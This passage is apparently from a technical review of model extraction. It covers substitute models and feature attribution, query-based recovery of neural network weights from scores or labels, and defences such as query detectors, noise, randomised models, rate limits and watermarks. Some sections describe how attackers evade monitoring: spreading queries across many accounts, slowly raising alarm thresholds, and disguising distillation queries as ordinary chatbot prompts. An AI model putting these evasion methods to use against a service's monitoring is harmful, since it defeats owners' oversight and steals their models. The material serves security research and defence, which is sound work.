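In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) directly compared targets with their copies. The targets were two neural networks that detect malicious Android apps and malicious PDF files, respectively. For each target, they trained three substitutes on its answers, with one, two and three layers. They traced each prediction back through the network to find the ten features that contributed most to it.

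On average, the Android substitutes shared about seven of their top ten features with their target, and the PDF substitutes shared about five and a half. The PDF detector has 135 features, so two random lists of ten would share less than one on average. The substitutes had learned something about which features the targets relied on, but an attacker who trusted their lists would have been wrong about roughly three of the ten features for Android and four or five for PDF.

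Inspecting a copy still worked better than the alternatives for someone without access to the model's parameters. When Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME, one of those alternatives, several times on the same input and model, the resulting lists of the ten most important features had less than half of their features in common.

The Android substitutes also agreed with one another more than with the target, sharing an average of about 8.5 of their top ten features. An attacker who trains several substitutes and finds that they rely on the same features therefore has only weak evidence that the target relies on them too, because substitutes trained on the same answers can share the same mistakes.

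Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) provide less direct evidence in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*. They extracted one copy of each target and made thousands of variants by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of the copy's neurons. For a chest X-ray classifier, the variants agreed with the target on about 96% of images. Each variant disagreed with the unaltered copy on at most 4.4% of images, but at least one variant disagreed with the copy on 30% to 74% of images, depending on the settings.

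The second range is less serious than it sounds, because 17 of the 5,000 variants at each setting would be enough to reach 74% if they erred on different images. The study does show that many different models fit the target about equally well. On US census data, variants with similar fidelity also differed in how evenly they treated Black and White people. Baltz and colleagues didn't test whether the variants relied on the same features.

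Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity*, but on eleven independently trained language models instead of extracted copies. They gave the models yes/no questions about a passage, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded how far the log-odds of "yes" moved. For a typical pair of models, one model's log-odds accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The figure was 45% for the effects of removing a sentence and 17% for the effects of removing a single word.

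Part of that gap arises because both models usually answer correctly. When the correct answer was "yes", the figures were 50% for the log-odds and 43% for the effects of removing sentences. When it was "no", they were 41% and 43%.

Chlenski and colleagues also used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to predict which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o. The predictions were more accurate when a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer. In the third of cases where that support was strongest, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In the other cases, it was right 47% of the time.

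*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It trained many substitutes for a computer simulation and found that those with similar predictions tended to have similar SHAP values, with a correlation of about 0.85. But this compares the substitutes with each other, and the Android result shows why that isn't enough.

If a substitute gives the same answers as the target, that is therefore some evidence that it relies on the same features, and the evidence is stronger when the features aren't closely correlated. An attacker can use the substitute to list features the target may rely on, but has to query the target to test them.

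### Tests that would settle a claim about a feature

The simplest test is to change only one feature. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of two emails that are identical except for the word "Sale". If the filter blocks just the email containing "Sale", they call the word important, but one pair of emails proves only that it is relevant.

To measure a feature's importance, the attacker can repeat the test on many inputs, giving the feature a new random value each time. Testing 300 inputs takes 600 queries, one for each original and one for each changed version. If the classifier's answer never changes, the attacker can be 95% confident that the feature affects fewer than 1% of inputs changed in this way, because a feature that affected 1% would go unnoticed in 300 trials only about 5% of the time.

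The starting points need to include both classes. Suppose the lender approves anyone with either income above 3. Lowering just one income of an approved applicant with (4, 4) would not change the decision, so both incomes would look irrelevant. Raising either income of a rejected applicant with (2, 2) above 3 would change the decision, showing that both matter.

When features are correlated, the attacker can look for queries that distinguish rival explanations. For example, the attacker can train two substitutes, one without declared income and one without recorded income. Both will fit ordinary applicants almost perfectly. The attacker then searches for an application on which they disagree, such as (4, 2), and sends it to the lender. If the lender approves, the substitute without declared income is wrong. DisGUIDE uses disagreement to make a better copy, but the attacker here uses it to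 test a specific claim about a feature.

The attacker can also measure fidelity on inputs whose features are drawn independently of one another. High fidelity on these inputs does limit how much a feature's importance can differ between the copy and the target, where importance is the chance that redrawing the feature's value changes the model's answer. If the two models agree on 99% of these inputs, the importance of any feature can differ between them by at most two percentage points. A redraw can change one model's answer but not the other's only if the models disagree on the input before or after the redraw, and each of these disagreements has a 1% chance.

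The argument fails for ordinary applicants. Redrawing one of two matching incomes produces an applicant unlike any in the data, and fidelity measured on ordinary applicants doesn't show how well the copy matches the lender in such a case. So the two could agree 99.95% of the time while using different features.

A functionally equivalent copy would have the same relevant features as the target, because relevance depends only on the answers. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025), which is about networks that classify graphs, sets a similar standard for copying a model's reasoning. The copy's explanations must match the target's, and its predictions must not change when irrelevant parts of the input do.

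All these tests use unusual inputs, which a model may treat differently from ordinary ones. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that deleting sentences can have unintended side effects for this reason. The target may also reject such inputs. If the lender rejected every application in which the two incomes differed, no query could show which one it used. If it allowed differences of up to 0.01, an attacker who had located the threshold could still find out by declaring an income of 3.004 against a record of 2.996.

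## Experiments that recover the weights of neural networks

A substitute can match its target's answers while relying on different features. An attacker who recovers the target's weights avoids this problem, because the copy computes its answers the same way the target does. Researchers have recovered the weights of small ReLU networks using only queries.

Each ReLU neuron sums its weighted inputs, adds a constant, and is on when the total is positive. The network's output is a single linear function of its input until a neuron switches on or off, and an attacker can detect the change.

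Suppose the lender now uses a network with two such neurons. From an applicant's income a, debt b and age c, it calculates

score = ½ × max(0, 3a − 2b − 6) − max(0, b − 4)

and approves the loan if the score is above 1. With an income of 6 and a debt of 3, only the first neuron is on, and the score is 1.5a − b − 3. If the debt rises above 4 while the first neuron stays on, the second neuron comes on too and the formula becomes 1.5a − 2b + 1.

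### Taking a network apart with scores

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat extraction as a code-breaking problem. Like a cipher with a secret key, a neural network with secret weights passes its input through alternating linear and non-linear steps. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist attackers who choose their own inputs. Neural networks are not designed to resist such attackers, so the researchers expected them to be vulnerable.

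The attack first looks for an input at which a neuron switches. Suppose the attacker holds debt at 3 and age at 30 and varies income. Near an income of 3 the score doesn't change with income, but near 5 it rises by 1.5 per unit, so some neuron must switch in between. A binary search finds the switch at an income of 4.

The attacker then measures how the score responds to each feature just above and just below that income, much as Milli and colleagues' attack compared gradients. Between the two sides, the response to income differs by 1.5, to debt by −1 and to age by 0. Every other neuron contributes equally to both sides, so its effect cancels out. The differences are therefore this neuron's weights multiplied by ½, the weight that the network gives to the neuron's output. The attacker doesn't know that factor, so can work out only the ratio of the weights, 3 : −2 : 0. The neuron's total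 must be zero where it switches, so if the weights are 3 and −2, the constant is −6.

These measurements don't show which side of the switching point the neuron is on for, because a neuron with all its signs reversed would switch at the same place and produce the same differences. To find out, the attacker makes a change that affects only this neuron and checks whether the score moves. Lowering income from 4 has no effect, while raising it increases the score, so the neuron is on at higher incomes.

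In a larger network, it can be hard to change one neuron's total without changing the totals of other neurons in the same layer. Carlini and colleagues could isolate a neuron this way in networks whose layers shrink enough from one to the next. For other networks, they had to search through combinations of signs, and a layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion combinations.

Once the attacker has recovered both of the lender's neurons, they can calculate the neurons' outputs for any applicant. The final layer is linear in those outputs, so three queries are enough to solve for its two weights and its constant. With a deeper network, the attacker would treat the calculated outputs as the inputs to the next layer and repeat the attack on that layer.

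Deeper networks are harder to recover because a search finds switches from every layer mixed together. The attacker can pick out the first-layer switches because those from the same neuron keep giving the same weights, while switches from deeper layers give inconsistent results. About half the neurons are off for any given input, and the attacker can't learn the weights attached to their outputs from that input, so partial results from several inputs have to be combined. Carlini and colleagues also found that an error of one part in a million in the first layer could become one in ten thousand in the second and ruin the third, so they refined each layer's weights before moving on to the next.

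| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The largest of these attacks took less than an hour, and its queries would have cost about $300 at Amazon's 2016 price. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used fewer queries on the same network, but its copy could be wrong by as much as 34.

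The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as inputs, and receives the raw output. It also assumes that the network computes with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Carlini and colleagues thought later work could relax every assumption except that the network is piecewise linear.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented a method at the 2024 Eurocrypt cryptography conference that recovers the signs without an exponential search. It nudges a neuron's total up and down and compares how much the network's output changes. The change tends to be larger on the side where the neuron is on, because a neuron that is off passes nothing to the next layer.

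### Following the decision boundary with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes in the score, but can still trace the decision boundary, which bends where a neuron switches on or off. The lender's boundary bends at a debt of 4, where the second neuron switches on. It follows 3a − 2b = 8 for debts up to 4 and 3a − 4b = 0 for larger debts.

The first label-only attack of this kind, published in 2024, needed a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time, according to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026). In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and three colleagues presented a polynomial-time version at Eurocrypt. It works as follows:

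1. Run a binary search between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary.
2. Find a second boundary point nearby, and continue in a straight line through both until the line leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there.
3. Measure the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend by moving along each feature in turn.
4. Repeat this many times, group the bends that come from the same neuron, and calculate its weights up to sign.
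5. Settle the signs, then move to the next layer.

Grouping bends by neuron is necessary because one bend isn't enough to determine a neuron's weights. With three features, the boundary is a surface and each bend is a straight crease in it. The neuron switches between on and off at a plane that contains the crease, but many planes do. A second crease from the same neuron, running in a different direction, leaves only one possible plane, and the neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to it.

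To determine a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at a bend the neuron causes in the decision boundary, walks along the boundary in both directions, and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a neuron in a later layer. This distance tends to be shorter on the side where the first neuron is on. The rule often fails at a single bend, so the attacker uses the majority result from many bends. The estimated number needed per neuron was about 100 in the first layer and 1,000 in later layers.

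### Neurons that almost never switch

The first neuron in the lender's network stays on along the entire decision boundary. It is off only for applicants whose score is zero or less, and the lender refuses all of them. The boundary therefore has no crease that would reveal this neuron.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, show that a similar problem undermines the polynomial bound, which assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. They trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For some neurons, the probability of switching fell exponentially with the depth of the layer. The number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to that probability, so a neuron that is off for one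 input in a million would yield about a thousandth as many bends as one that is off for one input in a thousand.

An attacker can leave out a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the network's answer, but a neuron that is always on affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left a single always-on neuron out of the ninth layer, the weights they recovered for the tenth were wrong. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but then the error levelled off.

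Cross-layer extraction deals with neurons that are always on. Such a neuron computes a linear function, and the attacker can't see it switch. But the attacker can see neurons in the next layer switch, and the inputs at which they switch depend on the always-on neuron's weights. The attacker therefore solves for the weights of both layers together. If the layer has only one always-on neuron, this gives its weights up to scale. If it has several, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights, which are enough to reproduce their combined effect.

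In tests with 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons, the method counted them correctly and recovered the mixtures almost exactly. But Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the Eurocrypt attack as entirely theoretical, because both assume that the attacker can locate bends without error.

The copy also treats these neurons as permanently on or off. If there are 20 of them and each leaves its usual state for at most one input in a million, the copy is right on at least 99.998% of inputs. The copy then has very high fidelity but is not functionally equivalent to the original. A feature that mattered only when one of these neurons switched would be missing from the copy.

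### Trained networks in 2026

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues demonstrated complete extraction of trained deep networks with score access at Eurocrypt 2026. They found that some weights are very hard to observe. If a neuron in one layer is always off at the inputs where a neuron in the next layer switches, the attacker can't learn the weight between them from those inputs. The two neurons may still be on together at other inputs, so the attacker can't ignore that weight.

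In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They attacked networks with 784 inputs, 10 classes and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, which they had trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

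Their main advance was a new way to determine signs without further queries. A neuron's weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary only on the side of a bend where the neuron is on. Over many bends, the angle between the boundary and the neuron's weights therefore varies more on that side. In a test on a larger network, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right using about 50 bends per neuron, while the older method got 337 right from the same bends.

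| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Neurons recovered | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 74 of 74 | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 103 of 106 | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 74 of 74 | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 105 of 106 | 99.744% |

The neuron counts include the 10 outputs. The attack missed only neurons that were active for at most 1% of the test inputs. The lowest agreement came from a network in which the attack had recovered every neuron, so missing neurons can't explain those disagreements. Numerical error is the more likely cause.

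Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, which look like noise rather than digits or clothes. A neuron that is almost always off for noise might often be on for real digits, so the copies of the six-layer networks could do worse on images that people would submit. The recovered weights are more convincing evidence, because after rescaling, each hidden neuron's weight vector was within 0.00001 of the true one.

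The attack is far too expensive to be a practical threat to a paid service. Each network has only about 14,000 parameters, but at Amazon's 2016 price the queries would cost about $530,000 for four hidden layers and $10.6 million for six. Sending them one at a time, at a tenth of a second each, would take 17 years for four layers and 335 years for six. The attack used almost all its queries to find and measure bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. It needed about 390,000 queries per parameter for four hidden layers and 7.5 million for six, while the 2020 attack on scores needed between 24 and 334.

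### Faster grouping and convolutional networks

The Eurocrypt attack also needs a lot of computing time to group bends, because it compares every bend with every other. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by using each bend to roughly estimate the weights of the neuron that produced it. Two bends from the same neuron give nearly parallel estimates, which a computer can check quickly. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the older method.

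Researchers queried a network trained on MNIST and, using only the labels it returned, recovered the weights, up to sign, of its first two layers and of 26 of the 64 neurons in its third layer. Recovering the second layer took 4.2 hours. They estimate that an older method would have taken almost 1,500 hours.

Chen and colleagues also extracted the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, so the attacker can combine bends from all the neurons that share those weights. The attack took about 2.1 billion label-only queries and 12.7 hours to recover 2,550 kernel weights.

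All the attacks so far assume the attacker knows the architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how to infer the design of convolutional layers from the weights that an attack recovers for individual neurons.

Suppose one neuron has non-zero weights only for a five-by-five square of pixels. It must belong to a convolutional layer with a five-by-five kernel, since a neuron in a fully connected layer would normally have a non-zero weight for every pixel. If the next neuron's square lies two pixels to the right, the kernel moves in steps of two pixels. The number of different kernels is the number of output channels.

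Many of these networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest result in each small block. The network's slope then changes when two results tie for largest, and the attacker recovers the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel. The attacker can work out the block size from these pairs. Liu and colleagues exactly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both with scores and with labels alone, using only a few extra queries. Other researchers had already shown how to infer the sizes of ordinary layers.

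These results don't extend to every image classifier. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and work on fairly small or simple networks. It targets larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic. A common 16-bit format has no values between 1 and about 1.001, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes needed to measure slopes.

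### Experiments that looked inside the target

In several experiments described as query attacks, the attacker had information that no outsider would have. Researchers often do this to test one step of an attack before the others are ready, but the results don't show that the whole attack works.

| Experiment | Access beyond the answers to queries |
|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020, with scores | None |
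| Eurocrypt 2025 attack on trained networks | Gradients and the states of the neurons |
| Eurocrypt 2025 attack on an artificial network | None |
| Ito and colleagues, 2025, cross-layer extraction | Bends located without error |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026, comparison of sign methods | Exact bends and exact weights |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026, complete extraction | None |
| Chen and colleagues, layers of 64 neurons and LeNet-5 | None |
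| Chen and colleagues, layers of 256 neurons | Gradients, to find the bends |

The artificial network in the third row had mutually perpendicular weights, and its constants were set so that each neuron was on about half the time. These choices make signs much easier to recover than in a trained network.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, built on the Eurocrypt code and found six places where it read information that labels don't provide. In one of them, it used the gap between the scores of the top two classes to detect the decision boundary. When they removed that access for a small network, the code recovered the weights of only 24 out of 256 neurons, down from 142.

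The researchers disclose that their experiments also used gradients, neuron states and true weights. After recovering what they could, they trained the rest of each copy on the target's labels, much as one trains a substitute. On two small networks, the copies agreed with the target on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs. Without the true weights, the step that determines signs made more errors, but the finished copies still agreed closely with their targets. On two networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, agreement was only 56% and 58%.

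### Parameters that no query can reveal

*Beyond Scalar Probes* credits Fefferman with showing that, under suitable assumptions, exact knowledge of the function a network computes is enough to reconstruct its parameters. For ReLU networks, this can hold only up to certain parameter changes that don't affect the outputs.

An attacker cannot learn the order of the neurons in a layer from queries, because the lender's score is the same whichever neuron comes first. The scale of each neuron's weights cannot be recovered either, which is why Jagielski and colleagues dismissed exact extraction as a goal. Attackers usually rescale each neuron's weights to a standard length.

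Labels reveal less about a network than scores or probabilities do. A classifier with several classes calculates a score for each and returns the class with the highest score. Biswas and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes the label. The added amount can even vary from one input to the next. An attacker who saw probabilities could detect the multiplication but not the addition.

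With labels alone, an attacker may not even learn how many neurons there are. The rule

3a − 2b − 2 × max(0, b − 4) > 8

makes the same decision as the lender's network for every possible applicant, with one ReLU neuron instead of two. A copy that uses this rule is functionally equivalent to the original, although the attacker hasn't recovered the network.

### What the weights say about the features

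An attacker who has recovered the weights can calculate exactly how sensitive the score is to each feature for any applicant. For an applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 3, another unit of debt lowers the lender's score by 1. For one with an income of 8 and a debt of 5, it lowers the score by 2, because the second neuron is on. In both cases, another unit of income adds 1.5. These figures hold until a neuron switches on or off, and the attacker can calculate the incomes and debts at which that happens.

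The weights can also show that a feature is irrelevant. Age has a weight of zero in both neurons, so it can't affect any applicant's score. In practice, recovered weights contain small errors, so the attacker knows only that the weight is very close to zero. The largest error in any weight in Carlini and colleagues' 2020 experiments was about seven billionths.

A feature with non-zero weights may still have no effect on the classifier's decision. Its effects through several neurons can cancel out, or it can move the score without ever changing the decision. Lowd and Meek proved that checking whether a feature is relevant can be hard even in a linear classifier whose weights are known. A layer of 128 ReLU neurons can have up to 2^128 on/off combinations, each with its own linear formula, so an attacker can't check them one by one.

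An attacker also cannot rank features by the size of their weights, because rescaling a neuron changes those weights without changing the network's outputs. If the attacker has recovered only mixtures of several always-on neurons, it makes no sense to ask what each one detects.

An attacker who has recovered the weights of a digit classifier can calculate exactly how each of the 784 pixels affects the score for "7" in a given image. But they can't read directly from the weights whether the network relies on a horizontal bar, a missing loop or an accidental pattern in the training images. To find out, they have to experiment on the copy, which they can do without limit and without the owner noticing. The network's developers have to run the same kinds of experiments to understand it, even though they have always had the weights.

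## Experiments on detecting and blocking the queries

Most of the experiments so far assumed that the owner answers every query. Miller and colleagues object that some attacks would fail if the owner checked the queries before answering. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, drew their inputs at random from the whole feature space. A random image looks like static, and a random loan application might come from a 19-year-old with 40 years of work experience. Such inputs are outliers for every class, so each one is suspicious by itself. In *When Not to Classify*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) argue that even ten of them would reveal the attack. Sending them through separate bots wouldn't help the attacker, because each bot's queries would still look odd.

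### A detector that reads the hidden layers

Wang and colleagues built a detector for a harder case, the attack by Papernot and colleagues described earlier, which queries the classifier with slightly altered real images. The changes move the images towards the decision boundary, which makes them a little less typical of their class.

To set up the detector, the owner runs the training images through the network and records the outputs of several hidden layers. For each class, the owner then fits a probability distribution to these outputs, which serves as a model of normal activity. The detector handles queries as follows:

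1. The network classifies the image, say as a 3, and gives a probability for each digit.
2. The detector calculates how likely the hidden activity would be for a normal 3 and for each other digit.
3. It compares these two sets of probabilities. If the network is confident of a 3 but the hidden activity looks more like that of an 8, the image gets a high score.
4. It divides a batch of queries into groups of five and raises an alarm if any group scores above a threshold.

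The 2018 experiment targeted a small network trained on handwritten digits. The attacker began with 150 labelled digits and sent 4,650 queries in five rounds. Wang and colleagues report the AUC rather than a detection rate with a matching false-alarm rate. The AUC is the chance that a random batch of attack queries scores higher than a random batch of ordinary images, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC levelled off at about 0.95 when scores were averaged over a batch, and was higher with groups of five. A later review by Miller and colleagues gives the result as 0.97 or higher.

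Detectors with the same AUC of 0.97 can have different false alarm rates. One might catch 94% of attack batches without flagging any legitimate ones, while another might have to flag 6% of legitimate batches to catch every attack.

Wang and colleagues' digit results don't support their claim that they detect attacks before the attacker has learned enough to evade the target. The researchers tested the detector only from the fourth of six training stages onwards, by which point the attacker's copy already classified 69% of digits correctly and evasion attacks based on it succeeded 80% of the time. Miller and colleagues' repeat on small colour photographs supports the claim better. For large batches, the detector's AUC passed 0.97 in the last two stages, while the copy was still not very accurate and evasion attacks based on it did not succeed very often.

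### Queries that look ordinary

Many attacks can use ordinary inputs. Four ordinary applications with exact scores would usually reveal the lender's rule just as well as four random ones. The two applications used to test whether the rule uses age can also both be plausible.

Attackers can query an image classifier with real photographs or generate convincing ones. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used an image generator to imitate the kinds of pictures the target classifies. They sent at most 45,000 queries, fewer than the number of images the target was trained on, and received only labels. Their copies performed about as well as those from earlier attacks without real data, which used about a hundred times as many queries. The textbook chapter *Reverse-Engineering Attacks (REAs) on Classifiers* says that newer attacks are stealthier than random querying, but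 that the hidden-layer detector still has significant power against them.

An attacker can also hide suspicious queries among harmless ones. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) tested an early detector for attacks on decision trees against an attacker who sent 40 cover queries for each real one, and reports that the detector still reduced the risk. At that rate, the attacker would also need about 70,600 queries instead of 1,722 to copy the German credit tree with complete inputs.

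### Attacks from many accounts

The detector PRADA measures the distances between the queries from one client and raises an alarm if they don't follow a bell curve. *FlowGuard* tested it on 200 artificial images from each of two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE. When one client sent all of an attack's images, PRADA detected 84% of the MAZE queries and 83% of the DisGUIDE queries, with no false alarms. When the attacker spread the images over 100 clients, PRADA detected none. Each client then sent only two images, so PRADA had only one distance per client to check.

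FlowGuard's own filter evaluates each query separately, using a model trained on legitimate images to estimate how probable the new image is, and blocks improbable ones. It caught 96.5% of the MAZE queries and all the DisGUIDE queries, however many clients sent them, but it also blocked 17% of legitimate images. If one query in a hundred came from an attacker, the filter would block about 17 legitimate queries for every malicious one. The test used a single data set and included no attacker who tried to evade the filter, which could probably be done by sending real photographs.

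Detectors can also pool the traffic from all accounts. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared windows of 1,500 language-model queries with past traffic. Their detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest windows and caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attack. It caught 94% of windows with 10% attack queries and 59% of those with 5% (75 queries).

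*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports a more demanding test on real chatbot conversations. The simulated attacker had 50 accounts, each as active as a typical user, and aimed to teach mathematics to a small language model. Khilar's best detector compares each account's topics with the previous month's traffic and looks for groups of accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. Khilar fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 17 new weeks, where it raised false alarms in about 2% of cases.

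| What the 50 accounts sent | How often the detector caught them in a given week | Points the small model gained on a maths test from 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a published data set | 100% | 10.4 |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary prompts | 50–57% | 7.6 |
| Real users' prompts, half of them mathematical | 4% | 2.2 |

The most successful undetected campaign used maths questions rewritten to sound like those of real users, and gained 4.4 points. Avoiding detection therefore substantially reduced the attacker's gain in this experiment. The reduction would probably be smaller against the lender, because every ordinary loan application with a score reveals something about the rule, whereas most ordinary chatbot prompts don't help a model learn maths.

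The detector also has serious weaknesses. Its alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so an attacker who starts early and increases traffic slowly can raise it. This tactic cut detection from 98% to 32%. Honest customers who ran a standard maths test from ten accounts set off the alarm every time. The attacker's accounts also made up at least 14% of those monitored. At shares of 2.5% or less, which are more realistic for a large service, Khilar found no detector that caught attacks reliably with few false alarms.

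### Adding noise to the answers

An owner who can't identify attackers can make every answer less informative. Earlier experiments showed that rounding or hiding scores forces attackers to send more queries, but honest customers lose the same detail. Adding random noise also makes the answers less useful to honest customers, and how well it works depends on whether the attacker can average it away.

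Suppose the lender adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each approval probability it reports. If it draws a new error each time, the average of n answers to the same application has a standard error of 0.05/√n. Averaging 100 answers reduces the standard error to 0.005, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.0005.

An attacker can also repeat queries to filter out noise in the labels. If the lender reversed 10% of its decisions at random, the majority answer from 15 repeats would be wrong only about 3 times in 100,000. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* proves that independent label noise multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor.

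The lender can prevent this by calculating the error from the application and a secret key. The same application then always gets the same error, so averaging the answers to repeated queries doesn't reduce it.

But the attacker can vary the application instead of repeating it. If age doesn't affect the score, a hundred applications that differ only in age have the same true score but different errors, and the errors average out as before. The lender could prevent this by giving similar applications similar errors, but the error that two applications share cancels out when the attacker subtracts one score from the other. The attacker can then measure a feature's effect more accurately than when the errors were unrelated.

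*Model Privacy* (2025) studies noise whose errors depend on one another and concludes that an owner can sometimes hinder copying with errors too small for honest users to notice. Some of its results assume that the owner knows which learning algorithm the attacker uses. *BESA* (2025) describes an attack on encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers for other models to use. The attack detects the kind of distortion the owner has applied and partly reverses it, which improved existing attacks by up to 24.63%.

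Adding noise to the scores hides a neural network's weights much better than it hides which features a model relies on. Near the lender's decision boundary, one extra unit of debt lowers the probability of approval from 0.50 to 0.12. That drop is more than five times the typical error in the difference between two noisy scores, so two queries are usually enough to show that debt matters. Attacks that recover a neural network's weights from its scores need far more precision. Reducing an error of 0.05 to one millionth by averaging would require repeating each measurement 2.5 billion times.

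Noise also affects honest applicants. If the lender based its decisions on the noisy score, an applicant with a true approval probability of 0.54 would score below one half about a fifth of the time. If it added noise only to the reported score, its decisions would not change, but label-only attacks would work as before. Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) point out that degrading outputs to stop theft generally also degrades the service for legitimate users.

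### Models that change

The owner can also switch between two classifiers at random. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, calculate how much error this causes for an attacker who trains a single copy on the answers. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the owner uses one of them with probability p, the best copy has an error rate of Δ × min(p, 1 − p). For example, if they disagree on 10% of inputs and each is used half the time, the error rate is 5%.

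This protection reduces the owner's accuracy. When two classifiers give different yes/no answers, one of them must be wrong, so an owner who tosses a coin between these two will be wrong on at least 5% of inputs. In Vorobeychik and Li's tests on spam filters, the benefit faded as the owner used more training data, probably because the two filters became more alike.

Randomisation doesn't hide the features either. In those tests, each filter used its own set of features. An attacker could repeat a query to estimate how often each answer appears, then check whether changing a feature alters that frequency. Evasion can also remain easy. Miller and colleagues criticise a defence that randomly varies a classifier's weights because, on some data sets, it lowered the success rate of evasion attacks only from 80% to 65%.

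Frequent retraining makes old answers unreliable, which could disrupt an attack that takes weeks but wouldn't stop a fast one. Tramèr and colleagues copied each of their Amazon models in under three minutes, so daily retraining would have been too slow. A retrained model will often use the same features with slightly different weights, so the attacker's list of features stays accurate longer than their copy of the model. Honest customers might also get different answers to the same application from one day to the next.

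### Query limits and prices

A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account may not stop an attacker who needs relatively few queries or has many accounts. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a detector that examines short runs of queries from each account, puts the number of queries needed at 6 million for Knockoff Nets and 20 million for attacks without real data. Under this limit, one account would need more than 16 years to send 6 million queries. The 45,000 queries that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber used would take one account 45 days, or 100 accounts less than half a day.

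Limits therefore depend on making extra accounts hard to get. *ADAGE* (2025), a defence for networks that classify graphs, suggests having a trusted third party verify each user's identity, or charging enough to make many accounts expensive. Honest customers would then lose some privacy or pay more.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. The puzzle gets harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. This can make an attacker's computer do up to 100 times as much work, while an ordinary user's does at most about twice as much. The method is a good deterrent to anyone who needs thousands of answers, but it may not deter someone who wants to test one feature, since that may take only two.

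### Why watermarks don't prevent copying

Watermarks help a model's owner prove afterwards that someone copied it, but they don't prevent the copying. For example, the lender could choose 20 implausible applications that its rule would refuse and approve them instead. If a competitor's model later approved all 20, it had probably been trained on the lender's answers.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares defences for language models by measuring how well detectors identify attack queries, how much altered answers reduce the copy's abilities and, separately, whether an owner can recognise the finished copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues find that rewriting the answers before training the copy can weaken the owner's evidence of copying but can also make the copy worse.

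A watermark works only if the copy inherits it and the owner can test the copy. A linear substitute for the lender's rule might not reproduce a watermark made of 20 unusual exceptions. If an attacker learned only that the lender ignores age, the owner would have no model to test.

### Lower fidelity can leave the features exposed

According to Zhao and colleagues, one common measure of a defence is the proportion of attacks it keeps below a chosen level of accuracy or fidelity. This measure suits an owner who sells predictions, but it can mislead one who wants to hide which features the classifier relies on.

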